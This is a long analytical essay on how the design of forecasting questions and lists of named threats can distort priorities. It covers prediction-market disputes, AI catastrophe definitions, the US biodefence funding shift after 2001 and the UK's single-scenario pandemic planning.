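Disputes on Polymarket are rarer. Wen and colleagues found 558 among 140,582 markets, or 0.4%, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) puts the share at less than 1% of markets settled through UMA. According to Webull, Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote. There were more disputes in part of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the number of markets has also grown. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports a cumulative total of 2.37 million by September 2026. Unlike annulled markets, most disputed markets still get an answer. Even an undisputed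 answer can fail to address what the question was meant to capture.

Better drafting might not prevent many disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes mainly come from events, such as conflicting reports or a delay in official confirmation. They may underestimate the role of drafting, since a flaw can be hard to spot until an event exposes it. The student debt rules, for example, would have looked exemplary in July 2022. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency also account for about 69% of the disputes in the sample, so the study provides little evidence about questions on AI threats.

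### What a price can hide

Even a small chance of a bad settlement can distort the price of a contract on an unlikely event. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster has a 10% chance of settling as Yes if there is no dispute. If there is also a 20% chance of a dispute, and a disputed contract is equally likely to settle as Yes or No, the overall chance of a Yes is 18%.

> fair price = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

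More than half of this price comes from the coin flip. A trader who knows the chance of a dispute can work out that the underlying risk is 10%, but a funder who treats the price as the probability will think the risk is almost twice as high as it is. If a new safeguard halves the risk to 5%, the price falls only to 14%.

Annulment can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a clear catastrophe, an 8% chance of a murky one that the platform would annul, and a 90% chance of no catastrophe. Traders get their money back after an annulment, so they can ignore the murky case. Someone who buys at a price of q gains 1 − q if there is a clear catastrophe and loses q if there is none. She breaks even when:

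> 0.02 × (1 − q) = 0.90 × q, so q = 2/92, or about 2.2%

The chance of catastrophe is 10%, more than four times the price. The traders have made no mistake, because the rules pay them to predict only the catastrophes that are easy to recognise. A diffuse failure, such as a decade of hospital outages with many contested causes, is likely to be among the murky ones. With the same beliefs about the future, other rules would lead to very different prices:

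| What the platform does after a murky catastrophe | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Settles it as No | 2% |
| Annuls the question | 2.2% |
| Settles it by something like a coin flip | 6% |
| Settles it as Yes | 10% |

Another problem is that nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, so the bet is worth nothing however likely extinction is. For the same reason, a forecaster who only cares about points should give the lowest probability the site allows. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any disaster that would close the exchange or make money worthless.

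### Which AI catastrophes would count

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The tournament defined a catastrophe by the number of deaths. An event counted as an AI catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period, and as extinction if the human population fell below 5,000.

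With eight billion people alive, the threshold for a catastrophe is 800 million deaths in five years. Suppose AI causes a long economic decline, with 50 million additional deaths a year for 40 years. Two billion people die, but no five-year period includes more than 250 million deaths, or about 3% of the population. A forecaster who answered No would be right. People could also permanently lose control of their governments and economies to AI systems without enough deaths to meet the threshold.

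Using the same death threshold for AI, pandemics and nuclear war makes the tournament's forecasts comparable. A short time limit helps separate a catastrophe from ordinary wars, recessions and disease. But a research funder who used the AI forecast as an estimate of all severe harm from AI would miss most diffuse failures.

One question in the institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is which scenario of AI progress the experts will eventually think best matches reality. This leaves more room for gradual change, because nobody has to identify a single event that crosses a threshold. But the scenarios describe AI progress rather than define catastrophe.

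### Precise questions and relevant ones

Making the question vaguer would not solve these problems. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them may get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts means very little. Precise rules also make it harder for people who were wrong to claim they meant something else, and they let critics see which harms the question leaves out.

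Some threats are lost because they never become questions. The system built by Bosse and colleagues produced 14,073 draft questions and discarded about 89% of them. To be kept, a question needed the top rating for quality and for clarity, and another AI agent had to be very likely to find the answer. The remaining questions covered twelve topics, including hurricanes, court cases and space launches, but not AI. Bosse and colleagues attribute the emphasis on current affairs to the news articles they started from, and they want consequential questions. Even so, an appendix lists clear and timely resolution among the primary qualities of a question and relevance to decisions among the secondary ones. That order is reasonable for the test of forecasting skill they were building, but a funder would need a different one.

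One remedy is a *question cluster*, a set of precise questions that together cover a vague threat. If the threat is a decade of AI-written code that nobody has read, a cluster might ask how many hospitals turn patients away because of software failures, how long they take to recover, and how many depend on the same component. No single answer would settle whether the threat had come true, but a steady worsening in all three would be informative. AI has made clusters much faster to write, since Bosse and colleagues' system wrote its questions in under a week. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each question deserves, and a cluster covers only the signs its writer thought of.

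Some indirect evidence suggests that splitting up a question helps. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had AI agents research and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each. Given these forecasts, an AI model improved its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). The model also had more research to draw on, which may explain some of the gain. The original questions were already precise, so the experiment does not show that a cluster of smaller questions can replace a vague one.

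In a *conditional question*, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Metaculus pairs two forecasts, one for if the condition is met and one for if it is not, and annuls the one that does not apply. Suppose forecasters put the chance of widespread hospital outages at 12% if a company releases a powerful coding model, and at 8% if it does not. The difference would interest anyone deciding whether to study such models, but it would not prove that the release causes outages, because worlds with and without the release may differ in other ways. The release and the outages must also each already have a yes-or-no question, so the writer still has to define "widespread".

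A *resolution panel* is more flexible, because named people settle the question by judgement. For example, a question about AI and mathematics could name one test and let a panel accept an equally impressive result on another. In the murky catastrophe example, a panel that was sure to recognise the harm would raise the fair price from 2.2% to 10%. Metaculus reserves its "Resolution Councils" for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% for impact. Even a panel could not settle some questions, though. If forecasters estimated how much of the risk of an AI takeover came from one model, the judges might know little more afterwards than the forecasters did beforehand.

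Panels also give forecasters a reason to study the judges as well as the threat. UMA's token holders are a kind of panel, and their bets show why judges need to be independent. They also have less freedom than they may seem to. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that when they upheld a No in 2026 on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin, one angry trader argued that they had no choice, because Polymarket had changed the rules and the voters had to follow them.

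AI judges are a possible alternative. The best model tested by Wen and colleagues agreed with UMA's final answer in 90% of 259 disputed markets, though UMA's voters may sometimes have been wrong. But AI judges may annul too few questions. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro to settle their 1,499 questions, and on their own these agents would not have annulled any. A judge like that could easily settle a question about an ambiguous catastrophe as No.

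### Do forecasts set research priorities?

These distortions can steer safety research only if somebody uses forecasts to choose what to study, and there is little public evidence that anyone does. Metaculus runs tournaments with nonprofits and government agencies that want forecasts to support their decisions. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, supported the work of Bosse and colleagues. This shows that funders find forecasting worth paying for, but no funder or AI company seems to have published a case in which a forecast led it to move money or staff from work on one AI threat to work on another.

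Forecasts may influence grants informally, in ways that no grant record would show. But where forecasting questions match research priorities, the priorities may have shaped the questions, because people tend to write questions about threats they already study. A funder could help separate these explanations by recording its planned grants before it sees a forecast and its final grants afterwards. It could also commission forecasts on one threat under two sets of criteria and show the forecasts from each set to a different group of grant-makers, to measure how much the criteria affected its funding.

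## Did the biodefence lists after 2001 pull research away from other microbes?

Forecasts have left few traces in funding records, but lists of named threats have left more. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the US government ranked dozens of pathogens by the threat they posed as weapons. It also gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its medical research agency, about $1.5 billion a year to study them. In 2005, more than 750 microbiologists complained that this was pulling research away from other microbes. NIH denied it and published its figures, which suggest that the microbiologists were wrong about non-biodefence research as a whole but don't show whether basic work on bacteria suffered.

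### Two lists of microbes

The first list predates the anthrax letters. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring a list of *select agents*, microbes and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received select agents.

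When the FBI investigated the anthrax letters, it asked for the names of all laboratories that held anthrax. The register of these laboratories was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had held its samples since before 1997 had never needed to sign up. New laws in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and required security checks on the people who handled select agents.

The second list set research priorities. In 2002, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute responsible for this work, began convening expert panels and ranked pathogens in three categories. Category A held the gravest threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, plague and Ebola. In testimony to Congress, NIH (2005) described Category B agents as moderately easy to spread and rarely fatal, and Category C agents as emerging pathogens that someone could engineer for mass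 dissemination in the future. The ranking was broader than these examples suggest, and by 2005 it covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, SARS and drug-resistant tuberculosis.

NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, called the increase planned for 2003 the largest for any institute in NIH's history in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002). Much of the money went on buildings and networks. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, NIAID's own review of the period, lists eight regional research centres and eleven high-security laboratories among at least 60 major initiatives.

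### The letter and the reply

Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005) complained to NIH's director in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*. They compared NIAID's grants from 1996 to 2000 with its grants since. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent had risen fifteenfold. Grants on other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%, and grants on *model microbes*, well-understood species that biologists use to study how cells work, had fallen by 41%. They called this a misdirection of priorities and a crisis for microbiology. According to Miller, in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, the signatories reviewed or received NIH grants, and 77 of NIH's own scientists then made a similar complaint.

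NIH's main answer was that the money was new. Fauci said the government had decided to spend it on biodefence, and if NIH had turned it down, other departments would have spent it for similar purposes without NIH's scientists or its usual review process (California Healthline, *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). In its full reply, NIH (2005) added that NIAID's non-biodefence budget had grown by more than 50% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH.

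The reply also attacked the letter's arithmetic. The first period lasted five years and the second only four years and four months, so the second was bound to contain fewer grants. This is easy to correct by scaling up the second period:

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change reported | Change after scaling to five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
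| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The correction removes about two-fifths of the fall for other disease-causing microbes, but most of the fall for model microbes remains.

A more serious problem is that the letter relied on four *study sections*, the committees of scientists who review grant applications. NIH said these four handled only part of the work on bacterial physiology, and that the number of committees reviewing such work had grown from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004. If applications on model microbes moved to the new committees, the letter counted that move as a loss of research. NIH's count across all committees showed that grants on bacterial physiology rose sharply from 2003. But that count did not separate model microbes from listed ones, so it can't show whether grants on model microbes really fell.

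NIH also pointed out that the microbiologists had searched a database of grant summaries, in which more summaries mention "plague" than describe studies of plague bacteria. This may have inflated the fifteenfold rise. It also suggests that a list could change how scientists describe their research without changing much else, since those who hope for biodefence money have a reason to mention a listed microbe.

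Biodefence and public health overlapped. Some biodefence money was going to three of the diseases that the letter named as important to public health: tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis. NIAID's spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and its spending on *Shigella* by 560%. David Fidler, in a letter reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), warned that billions spent on anthrax and tularaemia would not help in an influenza pandemic. He had a point about those two diseases, but influenza was also on the list.

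### Testing both sides on NIH's figures

The reply includes yearly totals of NIAID's research project grants, the standard grants for a defined piece of research. These totals include grants continuing from earlier years.

| Year | Biodefence grants | Other grants | Other grants as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82 | 3,168 | 97% |
| 2001 | 95 | 3,242 | 97% |
| 2002 | 190 | 3,398 | 95% |
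| 2003 | 491 | 3,478 | 88% |
| 2004 | 741 | 3,376 | 82% |
| 2005 (estimate) | 887 | 3,280 | 79% |

Research on other microbes made up a much smaller share of all grants in 2005 than in 2001, but the number of grants it received rose slightly. Whether biodefence displaced any of this research depends on how many grants it would have received otherwise.

One way to guess how much other research was lost is to extend the earlier trend. From 1996 to 2001, other grants grew by about 159 a year. At that pace there would have been 3,877 in 2005, or 597 more than NIH expected. Biodefence gained 792 grants over the same four years, which gives a displacement ratio (work lost elsewhere divided by work gained on the named threat) of 0.75. But growth had already slowed to 74 grants in 2001, and at that pace the ratio would be 0.33.

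Even the lower figure is probably too high. Congress had been doubling NIH's budget, and the large increases ended in 2003. This would have affected other research at NIAID even without the anthrax attacks. The rest of NIH is a better comparison because it went through the same boom and slowdown. Between 2001 and 2005, NIH's budget outside biodefence grew by 31% and NIAID's grew by 32%, so the displacement ratio, measured in money, is about zero.

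This comparison is good evidence against the claim that NIAID paid for biodefence by cutting its other programmes. But it would miss a loss shared by all of NIH. Congress may, for example, have counted the biodefence money towards its promise to double NIH's budget, and so given less to other research.

Inflation and a flat budget, which NIH blamed for the drop in other grants after 2003, explain only some of that drop. The average grant outside biodefence grew by 16% in two years, from about $426,000 to $495,000, while US consumer prices rose by about 6%. Laboratory costs tend to rise faster than consumer prices, but NIAID also seems to have been funding fewer, larger grants. NIH may also have reclassified some work as biodefence. It said that the biodefence budget had taken over funding for anthrax and plague studies from the general microbiology budget, which freed money for other grants.

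The totals are much less useful for judging what happened to model microbes. "Other grants" covers everything else NIAID funds, including work on HIV, malaria and allergies. After the correction for unequal periods, the letter's figures work out to about 31 fewer grants on model microbes each year. NIAID awarded 845 new grants outside biodefence in 2004 alone, so the totals could easily hide a loss of this size. The reply lists large increases for many diseases, such as 105% for tuberculosis and 63% for staphylococci and enterococci, but gives no figure for model microbes.

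Reduced research on other microbes could have harmed biodefence itself. Stanley Falkow, a leading researcher on how microbes cause disease, argued that new vaccines depend on basic discoveries, which would be much harder to make with dangerous agents than with model systems. Mike the Mad Biologist (2006), in *Microbiologists Overwhelmingly Oppose Bioterrorism Funding*, quotes him in support of the protest. NIH emphasised that biodefence research could help against other microbes. It argued that bacteria share many of their chemical pathways, so a drug developed against a listed species might work against others. Both claims are plausible and compatible, but neither side measured how much each kind of research helped the other.

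### The anthrax vaccine bill

In one well-documented case, biodefence did take money from other research. In 2003 the White House budget office wanted NIAID to secure 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Fauci had arranged for an extra $250 million to pay for them, but Congress removed the money, arguing that NIH should not be buying medicines. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that the order to obtain the vaccine remained, and that Fauci called it "an unfunded mandate".

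Senators from both parties objected to taking the money from existing research, but a deal to avoid this fell through in July (Miller, *Vaccine deal turnaround*). Fauci spread the bill, now $233 million, over two years. NIAID's other programmes, including AIDS research, would pay half of the first year's share, and biodefence would pay the rest. If the two years' shares were equal, the other programmes paid about $58 million, which was a quarter of the bill and 2.4% of their 2003 budget.

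NIAID raised the money by shortening grants, cutting five-year grants to four and a half years. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher, told Birmingham that this affected almost everyone with an NIAID grant. A biodefence team working on drugs to block an anthrax toxin also lost six months.

The sum was small compared with the new money, but the case shows how a specific description of a threat can limit a funder's choices. The government had described the threat so specifically that it could name a product and a number of doses, and when Congress withheld the funds, the money still had to come from somebody's budget. A vaguer instruction, such as "prepare for dangerous infections", would have let NIAID adjust its plans to the money it had. The specific instruction also got results. That October, NIAID signed contracts worth more than $150 million to test two new vaccines and begin production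 (CIDRAP's *NIAID funds further development of new anthrax vaccines* (2003)).

### Did the select agent rules drive researchers away?

Listing a microbe can also make it less attractive to study. To work with a select agent, a laboratory has to register, accept inspections and restrict who can enter. Some scientists feared that these rules would hinder the vaccine and treatment research that the biodefence money was meant to encourage.

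Beatrice Dias and three colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined this in 2010 by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. In both fields, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors arrived faster. But the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold across the two microbes after the new laws, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. Before 2002, there were on average 17 anthrax papers for every million dollars of US funding, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010).

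The rules can't account for all of this. For comparison, Dias and her colleagues looked at a microbe that was not on the list. Morse reports that research on it produced 26 papers per million dollars before the laws and 17 after, so the cost per paper rose by about half even though the select agent rules didn't apply. Biodefence money also paid for things that do not produce papers quickly, such as secure laboratories and drug development, and newcomers to a field need time to learn it.

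The most interesting result for the microbiologists' complaint is that new authors arrived faster. They may have been students who would otherwise have left science, or established researchers who gave up work on other bacteria. Only the second group would count towards crowding out, and the number of new authors does not show the size of that group. Somebody could find out by checking each new author's earlier publications.

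### When people are scarcer than money

Even if every dollar was new, the scientists were not. Training a microbiologist takes years, so a sudden programme has to hire mostly people who are already doing something else. Suppose a funder opens 200 posts on listed microbes, and 40 suitable people who would otherwise have left the field finish their training each year. If the funder fills all the posts at once, 160 people have to come from other work:

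> displacement ratio = (posts − newcomers − replacements) ÷ posts = (200 − 40 − 0) ÷ 200 = 0.8

If it opens 40 posts a year for five years, newcomers can fill them all and the ratio is zero. Both cases have the same list and the same total number of posts. NIAID's programme resembled the first case, since its biodefence budget grew more than 27-fold in two years.

The "replacements" in the formula are qualified people who take over the work that others leave. In 2004, 23.5% of applications to NIAID for grants outside biodefence succeeded, which implies that about 2,750 failed, though some researchers may have sent in several of these. When one bacteriologist moved to anthrax, another was probably waiting for her grant, which may be why the number of other grants held steady. The replacements' work may not have been as good, and few applicants may have been able to do some specialised kinds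 of research.

How many researchers moved into biodefence depends partly on how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. In an early version of his study of NIH calls for research on particular topics, Myers estimated that a shift of one standard deviation, which he describes as a qualitatively small difference, takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Biodefence offered individual applicants far less. In 2004 its grants were on average 39% larger than NIAID's others, and applications succeeded slightly more often (25.9% against 23.5%). Together, these differences made a biodefence application worth about 1.5 times as much as another, though this figure is rough because the grant sizes include older grants.

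Most of the scientists who moved to the listed microbes were therefore probably already working on something similar. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) summarises the published version of Myers's study, which found that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. The effect on the chance of applying was roughly 100 times larger in the top percentile of similarity than at the 80th. A biologist who studies *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless relative of anthrax and a popular model microbe, is much more likely to move than an HIV researcher. If so, crowding out would be concentrated in neighbouring fields, including the one where the open letter reported the largest fall, and would hardly show in NIAID's overall totals.

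Myers also found that calls for research on a particular topic may attract more productive scientists, enough to more than offset the extra cost. The fields those scientists leave may therefore lose more than an average researcher's output with each departure, so counting the scientists who left would understate the loss.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents tend to have. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields, career stages and kinds of funding, and among researchers who turned to COVID-19. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as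 changing journal preferences and delayed rewards. A researcher's first paper in a new field may be weak but still lead to valuable work.

If the penalty is real, a rush into research on a named threat has two drawbacks. The newcomers' work is worth less than their number suggests, and they may be reluctant to return to their old subjects when the money runs out. Birmingham reports that some people doubted at the time how many recipients of biodefence grants had experience with the listed pathogens. NIAID also rejected an application from Ariella Rosengard, one of only two researchers in the US known to have worked on true smallpox protein before September 2001. Alfred Sommer, a public health dean, was more relaxed about the rush. He expected many newcomers to contribute little and drop out, but thought some bright people would make a career of it.

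A funder of AI safety research could use the same reasoning before announcing a large programme on one threat. If it has many good applicants it can't afford to support, most of the people who move to the new programme can be replaced. If it struggles to fill its posts, the programme is more likely to take people from other work, and a slower start would reduce the damage.

In early 2026, NIAID told staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, as part of a reorganisation that was likely to give both a lower priority. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget was going to emerging diseases and to biological, chemical and radiation threats, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. If researchers now return to other microbes, that would suggest the biodefence label had kept them away.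 But NIH has also lost about a fifth of its staff since January 2025, and some of the biodefence work may move to another department. The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* allows NIH to transfer money to the department for treatments and tests against biological threats, and cites a law that lets NIH study whole "priority virus families" as well as individual pathogens.

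## What happened when pandemic planning rested on one scenario?

While the United States was ranking dozens of pathogens, the United Kingdom prepared for one kind of pandemic, influenza. By 2019 it had a reputation as one of the world's best-prepared countries. When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned its pandemic strategy almost at once. Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, partly because officials relied on a single scenario. Her evidence shows how an assumption in a planning document led to a missing capability, but it shows much less about the effect on research.

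### The reasonable worst case

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit at the centre of the UK government, assessed the main risks facing the country. It grouped similar risks around one *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a version of the threat that was meant to be challenging but plausible. Each scenario had to represent the consequences of its group and be likely enough to include, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance within five years.

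Infectious disease had two scenarios, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease:

| Edition | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

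The small numbers came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee advised that another new disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department used SARS as its model anyway and arrived at 200 deaths, a figure that looked like a forecast despite the committee's advice.

Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they thought influenza could stand in for all pandemics, not because it was too unlikely to include. The department put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, or about 14% over five years. Even if a coronavirus pandemic were only a hundredth as likely, its chance over five years would be about 1 in 700, far above the minimum for inclusion.

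The two scenarios also treated countermeasures differently. Officials left the effect of countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because it would depend on the virus. For the other new disease, the 2019 edition assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. No scenario covered a disease that could infect millions of people but might still be slowed by testing, tracing and quarantine.

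The national strategy, which dated from 2011, had the same gap. Its authors assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die. With 67 million people, that is:

> 67 million × 50% × 2.5% = 837,500 deaths

UK officials thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival in the UK. They therefore planned to cope with the deaths, up to 315,000 of which might come in the first 15 weeks. They expected to be able to adapt the plan to other respiratory diseases, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything".

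### How the UK came to lack mass testing

Public Health England, the agency that developed tests for new diseases, assumed that outbreaks would be small. Duncan Selbie, its former chief executive, told the inquiry that "large scale" meant a few hundred cases, and that the agency never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. England's specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely provided eight beds between them.

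In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in Exercise Alice. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts, or 13 per case. At that rate, the 2,000 casualties in the national scenario would have about 26,000 contacts, and 100,000 cases would have 1.3 million. A system designed to find 26,000 people over several months would not need the laboratories, software or staff required to find 1.3 million.

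The participants still noticed some of the gaps. Their 12 proposed actions included a plan for expanding MERS testing, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly carried out, but the paper on South Korea and the quarantine plan were not finished. By that September, the department had also paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods to reduce its workload.

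That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, so they could not practise stopping the virus early. In February 2017, ministers agreed that planners should consider pandemics with different characteristics and more radical ways to control transmission. The work plan of the board they set up to improve readiness included neither.

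When Covid-19 reached the UK, the government had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch. South Korea, which had expanded its laboratory network after MERS, could identify and isolate cases quickly. The scenario may also have slowed the UK's decisions. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government had focused too much on whether the reasonable worst case would occur and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

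### How much was the scenario to blame?

Influenza was a sensible first choice. It remains the largest predictable pandemic threat. Hallett criticises officials for effectively excluding other pandemics, not for putting flu first. Some of the preparation was useful against Covid-19. The health department's most senior official said the UK never ran out of protective equipment nationally, although some places did. Plans for staff absences, crowded hospitals and large numbers of deaths would help in any severe respiratory pandemic.

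Countries with other plans struggled too. The United States had SARS on its biodefence list by 2005 and still lost more than a million people to Covid-19. George Osborne, the UK's finance minister until 2016, said he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for people staying at home for months. South Korea and Taiwan responded well at first, but both had learned from recent outbreaks of MERS or SARS. That experience may have mattered more than how they described the threat in their plans.

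The UK was not ready for influenza either. Exercise Cygnus found that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe flu pandemic, and the board created in response did not meet for a year from November 2018. Money and attention were short for any scenario. It is therefore hard to say that flu planning crowded out other work, since there is little sign that it took people who would otherwise have built a testing system.

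Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, argued that planning for the effects of a pandemic instead of trying to prevent them was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before Covid-19, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but his argument is good. Officials who asked how to slow a flu pandemic would have had to think about tests, isolation and school closures, while those who imagined an unstoppable coronavirus would still have planned mostly for hospitals and mortuaries. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock, and added that a country also needs a plan for when everything else fails.

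Exercise Alice supports this view. Its scenario was narrow, with a named virus and 50 cases, but participants raised quarantine, border screening and the need to expand testing. Their advice would have been valuable in 2020 if the department had followed it up and somebody had asked how to apply it to millions of cases. The UK's use of narrow scenarios was less of a problem than its treatment of two of them as covering everything in between.

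Hallett recommends that the UK assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. She also wants assessors to give likelihood less weight and to consider prevention, long-term risks, and the harm done by the response. For pandemics, planners would vary the pathogen's characteristics, work out how severe the results could be, and set out possible responses with their side effects.

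Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, objected that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Five routes of transmission, three levels of severity and spread with or without transmission before symptoms already make 30 combinations. Somebody has to choose a few, and may choose the familiar ones, as Murray and colleagues did with cyberattacks. But planning for even one more scenario, a new respiratory virus at pandemic scale, would have exposed the gap in testing.

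### Did the scenario affect research?

The inquiry's evidence about research is limited. It reports that between 2009 and January 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, committed about £3.8 million to nine *hibernated* studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. That is very little for a funder that spends more than £1 billion a year, which suggests that research readiness was a low priority. It does not suggest that influenza research took money from research on other diseases.

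Research on masks, distancing and school closures is a more plausible case of steering, because planners who think a pandemic is unstoppable have little reason to pay for studies of how to stop one. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, told the inquiry that scientists should have run randomised trials of these measures. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, blamed the lack of good data on the difficulty of separating one measure's effect from everything else going on. Scientists ran only a few trials even during and after the pandemic, when the old assumption no longer held, which suggests he was at least partly right.

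British researchers could also consult the World Health Organization's list of diseases that most urgently needed research and development. The 2017 review of that list included MERS and SARS, and left out influenza because vaccines already existed. The WHO therefore treated coronaviruses as a research priority, while UK planners treated them as a small threat. Sorting UK grants from before 2020 by pathogen, and comparing them with grants in countries that used other scenarios, would help show whether either list had much influence.

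### Planning without naming the pathogen

In 2018, WHO added *Disease X* to its list to represent a pathogen that could start a pandemic but was not yet known to cause disease in people. Like other catch-all categories, it gave researchers no specific pathogen to study in a laboratory. Hallett counts Covid-19 as a Disease X, but the virus was also related to those that cause SARS and MERS, which were on the list by name. The named entries gave vaccine designers more to work with. Several Covid-19 vaccines used a way of stabilising the virus's spike protein that scientists had developed on related coronaviruses, including MERS.

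Planning by *pathogen family* is an attempt to get this benefit without guessing the species. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) sets research priorities for families of viruses and bacteria as well as individual pathogens, and includes an unknown "Pathogen X". In the *prototype pathogen* approach, scientists study representative members of a family in depth and hope the results will transfer to the others. NIAID's *Cross-cutting Pandemic Preparedness Efforts* describes a team that would track this research, check that it covers enough pathogens and direct resources to the gaps. Funders could then see which families nobody is studying. The plan's future is uncertain, however, now that the institute is giving pandemic preparedness a lower priority.

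The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had gone further in 2018. Its paper *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* argued that lists based on past outbreaks and old weapons programmes discourage people from thinking about other threats. It said planners should instead ask which traits would let a microbe cause a global catastrophe, such as spreading through the air or before people have symptoms. Hallett similarly wants the UK to concentrate on pathogens that adapt easily, spread easily, and can pass between people who feel well, while also considering how deadly they are.

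SARS and Covid-19 show the advantage of looking at a disease's traits. Coronaviruses cause both, but only Covid-19 often infected people without causing symptoms, which made it much harder to contain. Someone who knew only that the next threat would be a coronavirus could easily have expected another SARS, much as the UK's planners did. Knowing the virus family helps most with designing vaccines and drugs, but hospitals and contact tracers need to know how the disease spreads.

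For that reason, some planners now group pathogens by route of transmission. The Pan American Health Organization's *Q&A Pandemic Preparedness* describes a WHO initiative based on the idea that diseases that spread in the same way require many of the same systems and skills. Mammals and birds may carry about 750,000 undescribed viruses that could infect people, but the UK government's principles for pandemic planning list only five main routes: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. A country can prepare something for each route, which it could never do for each virus. The categories are imperfect, because a disease may use several routes and two diseases that share a route may need different responses.

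Governments can plan for a range of threats and still take the most likely one seriously. Sharma and colleagues recommend in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* that governments recognise the high risk from influenza and also build systems that can adapt to any threat.

### What the UK has changed

In its reply to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Departments must now consider several scenarios, and the UK Health Security Agency is assessing health threats under different assumptions, including some in which countermeasures work. But the government still considers the reasonable worst case to be the right benchmark for general-purpose capabilities.

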